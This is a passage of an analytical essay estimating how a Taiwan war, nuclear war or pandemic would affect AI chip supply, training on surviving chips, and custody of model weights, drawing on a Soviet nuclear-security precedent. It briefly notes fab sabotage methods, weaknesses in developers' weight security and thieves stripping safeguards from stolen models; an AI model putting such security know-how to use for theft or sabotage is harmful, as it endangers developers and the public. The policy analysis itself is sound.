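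Taiwan might ruin the fabs itself to keep them from China, but Yadav and Reason doubt that it would blow them up. The threat would be a weak deterrent, because China wants Taiwan mostly for political reasons, and carrying it out could hurt morale at home and give the United States less reason to help. They find quiet sabotage more plausible. Staff could contaminate the mirrors of a lithography machine or alter the masks, and individual engineers could do this regardless of their government's decision. They think an evacuation of key staff is less likely, because someone would have to identify the irreplaceable people among some 73,000 employees and get them off the island in time.

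China could also prefer the fabs destroyed. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC* reports one analyst's argument that China would become the world's largest chipmaker if Taiwan and South Korea stopped producing. The argument assumes that China's own fabs survive, and it concerns chips in general. It looks doubtful for AI chips, because South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects China's AI chip production to suffer badly without foreign memory.

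### How long replacement would take

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two very different estimates. One is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The other, from ChinaTalk, is that world chip production would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

The 20-month figure makes sense only if rivals catch up in fabs they already have, with their own engineers and machines, because one of ChinaTalk's guests considers three years quick for building a new fab. ChinaTalk's 15-year figure assumes the loss of Taiwan's whole chip industry, including suppliers of specialised materials, and a slow recovery of machines, fabs and know-how, at a cost of trillions of dollars. One of the experts it interviewed estimates at least a decade.

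"Early-2000s levels" is easier to believe as a measure of how many chips the world would make, since ChinaTalk credits TSMC with over half of the world's chips. It can't mean early-2000s technology, because Samsung and Intel make far better chips than anyone could then, and they would stop only if they ran out of Taiwanese materials themselves. But the total number of chips is a poor guide to the supply of AI chips. *The Endless Chip War* (Kumar 2026) discusses an estimate that roughly two thirds of today's chips use technology from before 2005, so the world could lose nearly all its AI chip production and still make most of the chips in its cars and washing machines.

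A simple model makes the two estimates easier to compare. Let s be the share of AI chip output that survives the war, and let output then grow by a factor g each year. The number of years needed to regain the pre-war level is

T = ln(1/s) ÷ ln(g)

| Share that survives | Output grows 20% a year | Output grows 50% a year | Output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 years | 7.4 years | 4.3 years |
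| 15% | 10 years | 4.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 30% | 6.6 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

For the 20-month forecast to hold, the world would have to keep nearly a third of its output and double it every year, while the 15-year forecast fits a loss of about 95% followed by slow growth.

If the fighting stayed around Taiwan, the surviving share would probably start below 10%, because TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging and some of the other packaging companies are also Taiwanese. Production could then grow quickly, because governments would pay almost any price, Samsung and Intel could switch capacity from phones and computers to AI, and the engineers already in Arizona would presumably stay. But Nvidia would have to redesign its chips for another company's process, which usually takes more than a year, and then raise the yield. Four to eight years looks more likely than either forecast,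 though a small change in the assumptions would change this estimate a lot.

Developments in 2025 and 2026 favour the shorter half of that range. ChinaTalk's guests spoke before TSMC had made any chips in Arizona. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* argues that China's chance to deny the United States access to TSMC's technology shrinks daily as the Arizona plants improve. An older article from the Council on Foreign Relations predicted that American dependence on Taiwan would last for decades, partly because TSMC did not intend to move its research or its most advanced production. Both can be true, because Arizona could restore a good supply of current chips within several years and still fall behind on later generations.

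Returning to the old level of production would not restore the old rate of progress either. The total computing power of new AI chips has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, which would be a 4.6-fold rise over 20 months. Even in the most optimistic forecast, the world would then be making less than a quarter of the compute it would have made without the war.

All these figures apply only if the United States and South Korea are still functioning. After a nuclear attack on American cities, with the grid damaged and ASML perhaps gone too, even 20% annual growth would be hard to achieve, and 15 years would no longer be a pessimistic estimate.

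### Who would gain

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would hurt Western AI far more than Chinese AI, because the West gets its best chips from Taiwan, while export controls have already cut China off from most of them. The Council on Foreign Relations says Chinese regulators are considering a ban on companies such as Huawei and Alibaba using foreign foundries, including TSMC, for advanced chips. Such a ban would make China less dependent on Taiwan's factories, so it would have less to lose if they were destroyed.

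But China still relies on Taiwan's chip factories. According to *Sovereignty in the digital era* (2025), TSMC is barred from supplying Chinese companies with chips at 7 nanometres or below, but that barrier is probably incomplete, since regulators are still debating a ban of their own. Smuggled chips alone make up roughly a third of China's AI compute, and nearly all leading AI chips, smuggled or not, come from TSMC. Vision of Humanity reports that China receives over half of Taiwan's chip exports. Many of those are ordinary chips for phones and other electronics, so losing them would hurt China's economy more than it would directly hurt its AI developers. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* concludes that the United States might keep much of its lead in compute, since it would stop selling chips to China, crack down on smuggling and still have Intel and TSMC's Arizona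 factories. The post presents this conclusion as uncertain and dependent on how quickly each country's own production grows.

As a rough estimate, if the world's current AI compute is 100 units, the United States has 72 and China has 10. About 60 of the 100 units were sold in the last twelve months. Suppose that Taiwan's output stops, neither country is bombed, and China's own fabs add 2.4 units a year, or 4% of those sales. (Huawei makes less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia, so the 4% figure leaves some room for smaller Chinese chipmakers.) If the United States produced nothing and China's output stayed constant, China would need about 26 years to catch up. If China instead doubled its output every year, it would pass the United States in the fifth year.

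To keep its present advantage of about seven to one, the United States would need 17 new units a year, well over a quarter of what the whole world was buying before the war. It couldn't make that many at first, so its lead would shrink. *Superintelligence Strategy* is right that the United States would lose far more new chips than China, but it would start with so many more that it could stay ahead for years, provided it kept its installed chips running. The loss of Taiwan therefore favours the United States if the race ends within two or three years, and China if the race lasts longer and Chinese production grows quickly. China's attempts to scale up production have had mixed success so far, according to Lawfare. Getting foreign memory and servicing the foreign machines in SMIC's own fabs are further problems.

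Capturing the fabs intact would change this assessment, but few of the analysts think China could do it successfully. ChinaTalk's guests say China could destroy Taiwan's chipmaking capabilities but not take them over, because the engineers would not cooperate and ASML would not send its staff.

In a nuclear war between the US and China, SMIC's fabs would be as exposed as Intel's and TSMC's in Arizona, and neither country could count on making new AI chips for a long time. South Korea and Japan would then have much of the remaining chipmaking capacity, if they escaped attack and could feed their people. Either government might control a large part of the world's supply of new chips while owning few of those made before the war.

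The NATO–Russia case is the most favourable to China. Taiwan's fabs would still be standing, their American customers would be ruined, and the United States could not enforce export controls or send a fleet. China would be the largest remaining buyer and could offer food, fuel and protection in return for chips. It could also threaten a blockade. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers a blockade a possible route to Taiwanese chips even without a full invasion. TSMC's output would decline as its machines wore out, but a few more years of production, mostly for China, could be worth more than everything SMIC makes.

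## What surviving chips and model weights could do

Even if every chip factory stopped, the chips already in data centres would keep working for as long as somebody could power and repair them. Stanford HAI counted 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and the total has probably grown since, so a country or company that kept 1% of them would probably have more than 170,000. How much it could do with them would depend on whether it wanted to run an existing model, adapt one or train a new one, because these tasks need amounts of computing that differ by factors of many thousands.

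### Why weights would outlast chips

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone and can be copied in hours. Suppose a catastrophe has a 90% chance of destroying each copy, independently of the others. With 10 copies, the chance of losing them all is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With 100 copies, it is about 0.003%. Chips can't be copied the way weights can, so if the same catastrophe destroys 90% of the chips, only 10% are left.

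It is fair to assume that copies of popular open-weight models would survive or be lost independently of each other, but not copies of secret weights. A developer that fears theft keeps few copies of its best model, probably encrypted and mostly in one country, so a single war could destroy them all or kill the people who hold the keys. Theft during a collapse would improve the odds that the weights survived by creating more copies.

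To run a model, someone who has its weights also needs electricity, cooling, chips with enough memory, and software that divides the model among the chips and converts text into numbers. Developers of open-weight models publish most of that software. The software for a secret model is private, and someone who had only the weights might need good engineers and a lot of time to rebuild it.

Damaged cooling would be less of a problem, since a data centre could presumably run slowly instead of shutting down. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), an account of how Meta trained an open-weight model on about 16,000 H100s, reports that training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips slowed themselves down in the midday heat.

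### Running, adapting and training a model

Models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces of words. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes two operations (single additions or multiplications) per weight for each token, and training takes six. Training takes far more computation in total, mainly because a frontier model is trained on trillions of tokens. The table assumes H100-class chips, each drawing 2 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, as at Huawei's Horinger site.

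| Task | Chips | Power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run one copy of a model with 70 billion weights | 2 | 4 kW | Continuous |
| Run one copy of a model with a trillion weights | 16 | 32 kW | Continuous |
| Fine-tune the smaller model on a billion tokens | 64 | 128 kW | 5 hours |
| Train a new model with 10^25 operations | 10,000 | 20 MW | 29 days |
| Train a new model with 10^26 operations | 10,000 | 20 MW | 290 days |

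Almost any organised group of survivors could manage the first two rows, even without good chips. For *DumpsterCluster* (2026), Cao, Guo and colleagues put 128 used Nvidia V100s, a chip released in 2018, in second-hand servers and ran them for a year. The whole system would cost about $22,000 at March 2026 prices. It ran Llama-70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, at a competitive speed, but only after the team wrote its own software to suit the chips' small memories and slow connections.

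The old chips used far more electricity. On an average grid, their carbon emissions per token were more than 40 times those of current hardware when running the 70-billion-weight model, and about four times when running a model with 8 billion weights. Survivors with more chips than they could power would therefore run the newest ones and keep the old ones in reserve.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new material. A billion tokens, roughly 7,500 books, is enough to cover the repair manuals for a country's surviving machinery. Fine-tuning on that much text takes about 4 × 10^20 operations, less than 1/200,000 of the largest run in the table. People to judge the model's answers may be harder to find than chips. Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 in six rounds, and for each round it collected new human judgements of which answers were better.

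An AI model first learns to predict text in a long stage called pretraining. More intensive training afterwards can improve the model considerably without repeating that stage. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Anthropic's own data, in which three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The article attributes gains of this kind to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. An actor with an old model and a moderate number of chips might therefore be able to improve it, although reinforcement learning can also use a lot of compute.

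### A training run on 10,000 chips

Training a new model is the hardest of these tasks, but it takes fewer chips than the size of today's data centres suggests. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run cluster gets useful work out of roughly 40% of that. With 10,000 such chips,

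time = 10^26 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 290 days

Ten thousand chips are less than 0.1% of the world's stock and about 0.5% of China's. They would draw about 20 megawatts and use 140 gigawatt-hours over the run. Diesel generators would burn about 120,000 litres a day to supply that power, so the run realistically needs a working power station, though a small hydroelectric dam would be enough.

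AI training is hard for a damaged grid to support because its power demand is uneven. Thousands of chips pause together to wait for data or save their work, then start again. With 16,000 chips, Meta saw its power use jump by tens of megawatts in an instant. A national grid can absorb such a jump, but a town's repaired grid, cut off from its neighbours, might trip unless the operators had batteries or gave the chips dummy work during the pauses.

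Breakdowns would be frequent but manageable. In 54 days of training, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 10,000 chips would have one about every five hours. The software regularly saves the model's state, so each interruption loses only the work done since the last save. Meta still spent over 90% of the time on useful training, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

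Larger clusters lose more training time to failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a cluster of that size fails every 18 minutes and can take 10 minutes to restart, which leaves 44% of the time for training. The paper's method raises this to 80%. A survivor with 10,000 chips would avoid most of this loss.

The estimate of 290 days may be too low for several reasons. Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, and the exceptions may be the strongest ones. In a reply to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov considers 3 × 10^26 operations possible for Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's largest models. That would keep 10,000 chips busy for almost two and a half years. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's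 *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). An actor without Anthropic's methods would need more operations to train an equally good model.

The calculation also covers only the final training run. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 chips for 290 days would cost about $140 million. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that presumably pays for serving customers, but a lot of the rest pays for experiments that show which design and data to use in a full run. A survivor that had a known recipe could skip many of these experiments by repeating it. It would also need the prepared training data. Otherwise it would have to collect and clean trillions of tokens again, perhaps without a working internet, although a surviving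 model could write some of the missing text.

Know-how is the hardest of these gaps to quantify. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers that were making arithmetic errors, and finding the causes took several hours to several days. In one case, the fault appeared in 32 of two trillion numbers. Engineers who had never trained a model at this scale might not notice such an error until it had spoiled months of work.

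### How long the chips would last

Meta's log also gives a first estimate of wear. It attributes 148 interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to the high-bandwidth memory beside them, on a cluster of 16,384. Scaled up from 54 days to a year, this gives

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9% of chips a year

The percentage printed beside the 148 implies a smaller count of about 126, which would lower the rate to 8%.

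Not every interruption means a chip has died, so the true rate of loss is probably lower. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates faults that need a repair or a reset from those after which training can restart on the same hardware. Restarting was enough for 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, and for 73% in a study of a 256-chip cluster. If those shares held for Meta's chip faults, the annual loss would be about 7% or 2.5%, respectively.

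Newer data suggest a failure rate near the lower end of the range. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a cluster of some 32,000 chips, with about 30% of them caused by faults in the chips' memory or computing circuits. With eight chips to a server, such faults would affect roughly 3% of chips a year, and some of those chips would have worked again after a reset. Cao and colleagues kept second-hand V100s in service for a year, although they had first stress-tested the chips, discarded the weak ones and installed 10% extra.

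GPUs in other clusters failed much more often. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, a 2024 survey, cites one or two GPU failures a week among the 384 chips that trained an earlier model, BLOOM, or 14–27% a year. GPUs in the American supercomputer Titan lasted about 2.8 years on average, and *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses this figure to justify a loss of 30% a year. That looks pessimistic, because the replacements fitted in 2017 lasted much longer. But *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor, and the vendor might not exist after a catastrophe.

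If a constant share d of the working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is (1 − d)^t.

| Annual loss | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 23 years |
| 9% | 62% | 39% | 7 years |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | 2 years |

For a data centre with decent power and maintenance, a loss rate between those in the first two rows seems most likely. Dirty power, dust and bad cooling would raise it, as would ageing, which a constant rate ignores. Even so, a country with two million chips that lost 30% of its remaining chips each year would take about 15 years to fall below the 10,000 in the example.

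A shortage of other parts might stop the machines sooner. Chips need power supplies, network switches, pumps and disks, and all of these fail. Technicians can keep some servers running by taking parts from others, and a country with too little electricity to run all its chips would have plenty of idle servers to use for parts. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimates that a large system in ordinary operation needs 5–20% spare capacity to cover GPU failures. A country that could power only half its chips would have far more spare capacity than that.

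Wear would therefore have little effect on who leads in the first few years. An actor that could still buy new chips would pull ahead long before its rivals' old ones failed. Wear would matter more if nobody could make AI chips for a decade, as might happen after a nuclear war between the United States and China.

### Better methods on old chips

Better algorithms can make a shrinking stock of chips more useful. If the number of operations needed for the same result falls by a factor of k each year, and a fraction d of the chips wears out, the effective size of the stock changes by a factor of k × (1 − d) a year. To keep the effective size constant, algorithms need to improve by only 10% a year with 9% annual wear, but by 43% with 30% wear.

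Recent progress has been much faster than either. IT之家 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, credits better algorithms with much of the recent gain in capability. Nesov guesses that methods that arrived in 2026 cut the compute needed by a factor of about three. The compute needed for capable models is falling enough that Anthropic now wants regulation of large developers' models to start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold it supported before. The 10,000 chips in the example could finish a run of that size in a month.

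Progress would slow after a catastrophe, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

A developer that lost 90% of its research compute and half of its researchers would progress at about a quarter of its old speed. If its methods had been improving threefold a year, they would now improve by about 30% a year. That is enough to offset annual chip wear of 9%, but not 30%. The formula describes frontier companies under normal conditions, and nobody knows how well it holds after losses this large.

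Another limit is that many improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In his made-up illustration, one technique saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. He thinks this matters little for AI companies, whose runs keep growing. But a survivor whose runs had to shrink would lose some of the efficiency gained before the catastrophe. A group with 10,000 chips could still do runs large enough to keep most of those gains. A group with 100 would need eight years to reach even 10^25 operations, so it would do better to fine-tune an existing model.

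### Losing the stock and losing the supply

Whether a country can recover lost compute depends mostly on whether new chips keep arriving. A country with 100 units of compute, growing 2.5-fold a year, would have 250 units after one year and 625 after two. If a disaster destroyed 90 of the original 100 units but the new chips still arrived as planned, the country would have 160 units after one year and 535 after two, leaving it about two months behind schedule. If all 100 units survived but no new chips arrived, it would still have only 100 after two years, and the gap would keep growing.

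A more detailed 2026 simulation supports the same conclusion for the United States and China. It combines forecasts of chip production with a model of algorithmic progress to estimate how long losing compute would delay each country in reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Losing 50–90% of installed compute causes very little delay. Losing the supply of chips causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but the effect fades once a country has installed most of the compute it needs. Losing both adds little to the peak, but the delay stays large for longer. A country that also kept losing 90% of its new chips would fall much further behind. Overall, the simulation suggests delays of roughly one to five years, and at most three when the loss comes in the last year before superintelligence.

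In the simulation, a country pools its surviving compute and gives 90% of it to its leading developer, which stops serving customers and uses everything for research. This nearly cancels the effect of losing both existing chips and the supply of new ones. After smaller losses, the leading developer can end up with more compute than it had before. For example, if a developer normally uses a fifth of its country's compute, the country can lose 78% and the developer will still have about as much as before, since 90% of the remaining 22% is about a fifth.

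These results assume that a state keeps paying for new data centres on the old schedule, and the simulation leaves out investors and insurers, who would probably want to stop. That assumption may suit a limited attack on a country whose economy still works, but it fits a global catastrophe poorly. In the NATO–Russia case, Taiwan could go on making chips for a while, but a ruined United States could neither pay for them nor power them, so it would lose its supply of new chips as well as much of its existing stock. China would keep its stock and perhaps gain some of that supply. In the US–China case, both countries would lose their stock and their supply and have no functioning economy to rebuild them, so a limit of three or five years on the delay would be far too optimistic. The pandemic case fits better, because the installed chips would survive and the fabs could reopen when their workers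 came back.

The result on pooling should hold up better than the others, since pooling needs no new construction. It needs a government strong enough to take chips from their owners, and working connections between sites. Salpekar and colleagues report that signals between chips in neighbouring data-centre buildings already take about 30 times as long as signals within one rack. They handle the delay by keeping a full copy of the model in each building and exchanging only updates. If cables across the country were damaged, pooled chips would be more useful for separate experiments, or for running finished models, than for one big training run.

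A single intact site might be enough for that run. If Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents worked as efficiently as the chips in the example, they could do 10^26 operations in about 36 days.

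## Who would control chips and weights if states collapsed

The owner of a site like Horinger might lose it after a catastrophe. Huawei controls it partly because the Chinese state would stop anyone who tried to take it, and American developers rely on their own government for the same protection. If a state could no longer enforce ownership, control would pass to whoever could guard the building and keep the machines running.

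### What protects weights and clusters today

Developers protect their weights mainly with their own security. Anthropic said in a February 2026 risk report that its measures include requiring a second employee to approve requests for access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. It built these defences to stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies, but said they could not handle sophisticated insiders or the best state-backed hackers.

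RAND, an American research institute, rates this kind of protection on a five-level scale. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates, while levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop attackers working for a government. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). But Anthropic conceded much the same weakness in its own August risk report.

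Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. This is probably partly because working states punish theft. A thief risks prison, and a company that used a rival's weights would risk a ruinous lawsuit. Some states also require developers to take precautions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to protect them from theft and unauthorised release.

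Smugglers have brought advanced chips into China despite export controls, which shows that these controls can fail even when a rich government enforces them. Large clusters are less likely to be stolen than single chips because they are hard to move and easy to guard, but this protection depends on someone continuing to pay the guards.

### What would fail first

No state has collapsed around a frontier AI developer, so any order in which controls on chips and weights would fail is a guess. Legal deterrence would probably fail early, because an employee who doubts that the courts will exist next year has little reason to fear a trial. Export controls would weaken at about the same time, since they need customs officers, investigators and help from foreign governments.

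Pay would probably fail next. AI engineers receive much of theirs in shares, which could become worthless within days, and guards need wages that still buy food. The technical controls might last longest, but they need electricity and people to maintain them. A blackout would stop remote hacking by shutting down the computers, but it would also disable cameras and alarms once their backup power ran out. The main threat would then shift from hackers to people nearby.

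Strict controls could also lock out the rightful owners. If two people must approve access and one of them dies, the weights may be safe from theft but unusable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses confining a model's weights to a few sites so that outsiders can monitor its use. That would leave fewer sites to guard after a collapse, but also fewer copies that might survive a war. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) discusses hardware that would enforce who may use the weights. Such hardware would not depend on paid staff, though someone trustworthy would still have to hold the keys.

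A severe pandemic could make it harder to keep chips and weights secure than a nuclear war would. A pandemic would leave them all intact while the guards, the police and the people who pay them gradually stopped coming to work, whereas a war would destroy many of the chips and weights along with the state that protected them.

### Soviet nuclear weapons after 1991

The closest precedent is the break-up of the Soviet Union into fifteen states in December 1991. *What Happened to the Soviet Superpower's Nuclear Arsenal?* (Allison, 2012) counts 35,000 nuclear weapons at thousands of sites across eleven time zones. About 3,200 strategic warheads, most on intercontinental missiles, were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

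The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes guards who went months without wages, some of whom deserted and left weapons and nuclear material unguarded. Some sites couldn't pay for electricity, and their alarms and cameras shut off when the power was cut.

The United States responded with the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, often called Nunn–Lugar after the senators who proposed it. The Senate approved it by 86 votes to 8, about a month before the Soviet Union dissolved (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2012). Harahan's *With Courage and Persistence*, the programme's official history, describes how American money and expertise helped safeguard and dismantle nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Related programmes funded civilian work for weapons scientists. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* puts the annual budget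 at $400 million at first and over $1 billion later.

Fourteen of the fifteen Soviet successor states now have no nuclear weapons. Dick Cheney, then the American defence secretary, predicted that 250 would be lost, but Allison writes that not one has turned up outside Russian control. Journalists and Russian officials said some warheads might be missing. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons in Russia* also cites an American general, Eugene Habiger, who visited Russian storage sites in 1997 and 1998 and had no major concerns about their security. However, he saw only a few of the sites, and his visits began six years after the Soviet collapse.

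The record for nuclear material is worse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counted 290 incidents of trafficking or malicious intent between 1993 and 2019, according to Power Technology. Twelve involved enriched uranium and two involved plutonium. By the end of 2025, the IAEA's count of probable trafficking or malicious use had reached 359, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). These figures cover the whole world and include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. They also don't give quantities, so they are a poor guide to how much material is still missing.

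Allison credits determined cooperation between the American and Russian governments with preventing a worse outcome. The Stimson Center adds that the programme was possible only because Moscow needed help and Washington was generous to a beaten rival. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in the programme's early years that it had done relatively little.

The dates give Cato's argument some support. Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed the main agreement in June 1992, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes, six months after the Soviet collapse. By then the military had brought the smaller, tactical weapons back to Russia from the other republics. American money probably mattered a lot over the following decade, but a surviving chain of command must be the main reason the weapons stayed under control in the first six months. Russia had lost its empire and much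 of its income, but it still had a general staff whose orders officers obeyed, which a country that had lost its capital and a large part of its population might not have.

### How far the precedent applies to AI

The biggest difference is that weights can be copied without leaving anything missing. Cheney's 250 weapons would have been 0.7% of the arsenal, a frightening loss that still left the other 99.3% secure. With weights, one leak gives away everything. Suppose that each of n people with access has a 0.7% chance of letting a copy escape, independently of the others. Then

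chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.993^n

which is 30% for 50 people and 97% for 500. A rule that two people must act together would reduce these chances considerably, for as long as somebody enforced it.

An inspector can count warheads and notice if one is missing, but a developer whose weights had leaked would still have its own copy and might not notice. The lack of confirmed weight thefts is therefore weaker evidence of good custody than the lack of missing warheads. Leaks are also permanent. The United States could pay to dismantle a missile, but buying back leaked weights would not undo the leak, because the seller may have kept a copy.

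Stolen weights lose their value quickly in normal times. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If a thief kept a leading model for two years, many others could match it with much less compute. After a collapse, with little research going on, the same model could stay valuable for much longer.

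A local authority that seized a large data centre might not be able to do much with it without the owner's engineers and software. Ukraine was in a similar position after the Soviet Union collapsed, when it had nuclear missiles on its territory but Moscow had the launch codes.

The chips are portable. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips come to roughly 160 tonnes, or perhaps ten lorry loads. Finding another building with the necessary cooling, cabling and 20 megawatts of power is much harder. Looters could therefore leave a cluster unusable for training while supplying dozens of small groups with enough chips to run models that were already trained.

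A similar programme would also need a funder. The original $400 million a year is only about 1% of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure, so cost alone would not rule one out, but the funder's motives might. In the NATO–Russia case, China could probably afford to secure American chips and weights, but it would want to use them, whereas the United States mostly wanted Soviet weapons locked up or destroyed. In the US–China case, the job would fall to countries such as Japan or South Korea, if they were still able to do it. In the pandemic case, every government would be short of both guards and money.

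### Who could use what escaped

The threats to model weights that RAND lists range from simple deception of employees to a military takeover. A military takeover is a remote danger in the United States in 2026, but in a collapsed state, armed men seizing a data centre would be one of the more likely events, though other groups could also take control.

| Holder | What it would probably have | What it could do with it | What it would lack |
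|---|---|---|---|
| Regional government | Data centres and power stations in its area, some police | Run models for public services, and train new ones if a large site was intact | The owner's engineers and software |
| Army unit | Buildings, fuel and equipment it had seized | Run models for planning and cyberattacks | Engineers, spare parts and a lasting income |
| Firm | Weights, code and part of its staff | Keep improving its own models | Protection, food and paying customers |
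| Criminal group | Copied weights and some loose chips | Commit fraud and cyberattacks, or sell copies | A large site that it could hold openly |

All four could misuse an existing model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that thieves could strip the safeguards from stolen models and would lack developers' legal and commercial reasons for caution. A criminal group might do great harm this way with a few dozen chips.

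Leading AI development is much harder than controlling chips and weights, because the leader has to keep making better models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that know-how, unlike weights, can't be gathered on a few secure servers. Someone who studied stolen weights could work out some of the methods behind them, though probably not enough to repeat the training.

This favours a regional government and a firm acting together. The government could supply electricity, food and protection, and the firm would know how to use the machines. An army unit could replace the government if it fed the engineers and persuaded them to stay. Because AI systems now do some of the research, an actor with a strong stolen model and a large cluster would need fewer human experts than it would have needed two years ago. It is unclear how many fewer, especially when hardware is failing and the usual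 suppliers are gone.

### What open-weight models change

No one has exclusive custody of open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot published Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights (Tunguz 2026). Running a copy at one byte per weight would take about 45 H100s and 90 kilowatts. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that have earned Anthropic its revenue.

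Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by four months on average since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates a longer lag in cyber capabilities, of six to seven months. A criminal group could therefore already have roughly the hacking ability of the best closed models of spring 2026 without stealing model weights.

No one could round up all the copies of open-weight models either. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes weaknesses that would matter more if the authorities disappeared. For most kinds of misuse, a collapse would therefore affect enforcement much more than access to the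 models.

Custody still matters for any capabilities that closed models, including unreleased ones, have beyond this. In August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model slightly more capable overall than its Claude Mythos 5. The gap between unreleased and released models may have grown since then.

A secret model that was six months ahead when the war began could still be the best in the world five years later, because nobody had managed to train a better one. Open-weight developers normally close a lead of that size within months, but after a catastrophe they might not, because they would need chips, electricity and some reason to keep publishing. The House committee also argues that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It was making a case for American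 alternatives and may overstate this, but if it is even partly right, the loss of the American developers would slow the Chinese ones too.

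## Where AI researchers would go

A group that seized a data centre and copied the best weights would still need people who knew how to improve a model. The evidence on the role of researchers is better than on most other inputs, because economists have studied several countries that lost their scientists or stopped paying them. These studies cover chemistry, mathematics and university science in general, since no country has yet lost its AI researchers.

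### Where they live and where they trained

China now employs more of the world's leading published AI researchers than the United States. For a 2026 analysis, The Economist traced the education of almost 4,000 people who wrote 600 randomly sampled papers for the December 2025 NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. About 37% of them worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. Half started their studies in China, up from 29% in 2019, while the share who started in the United States fell from 20% to 12%.

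This measure may overstate China's strength, because Chinese scientists often need conference papers to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work for companies that publish little. The American share of people who know how to train the best models is therefore probably higher than in these figures.

About 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a Chinese undergraduate degree, as many as have an American one. In a sample of Chinese-born authors working in the United States in 2019, 87% were still there in 2025. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees signs that fewer Chinese researchers are arriving, and Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. The United States would find it harder to replace lost researchers through immigration than it would have ten years ago.

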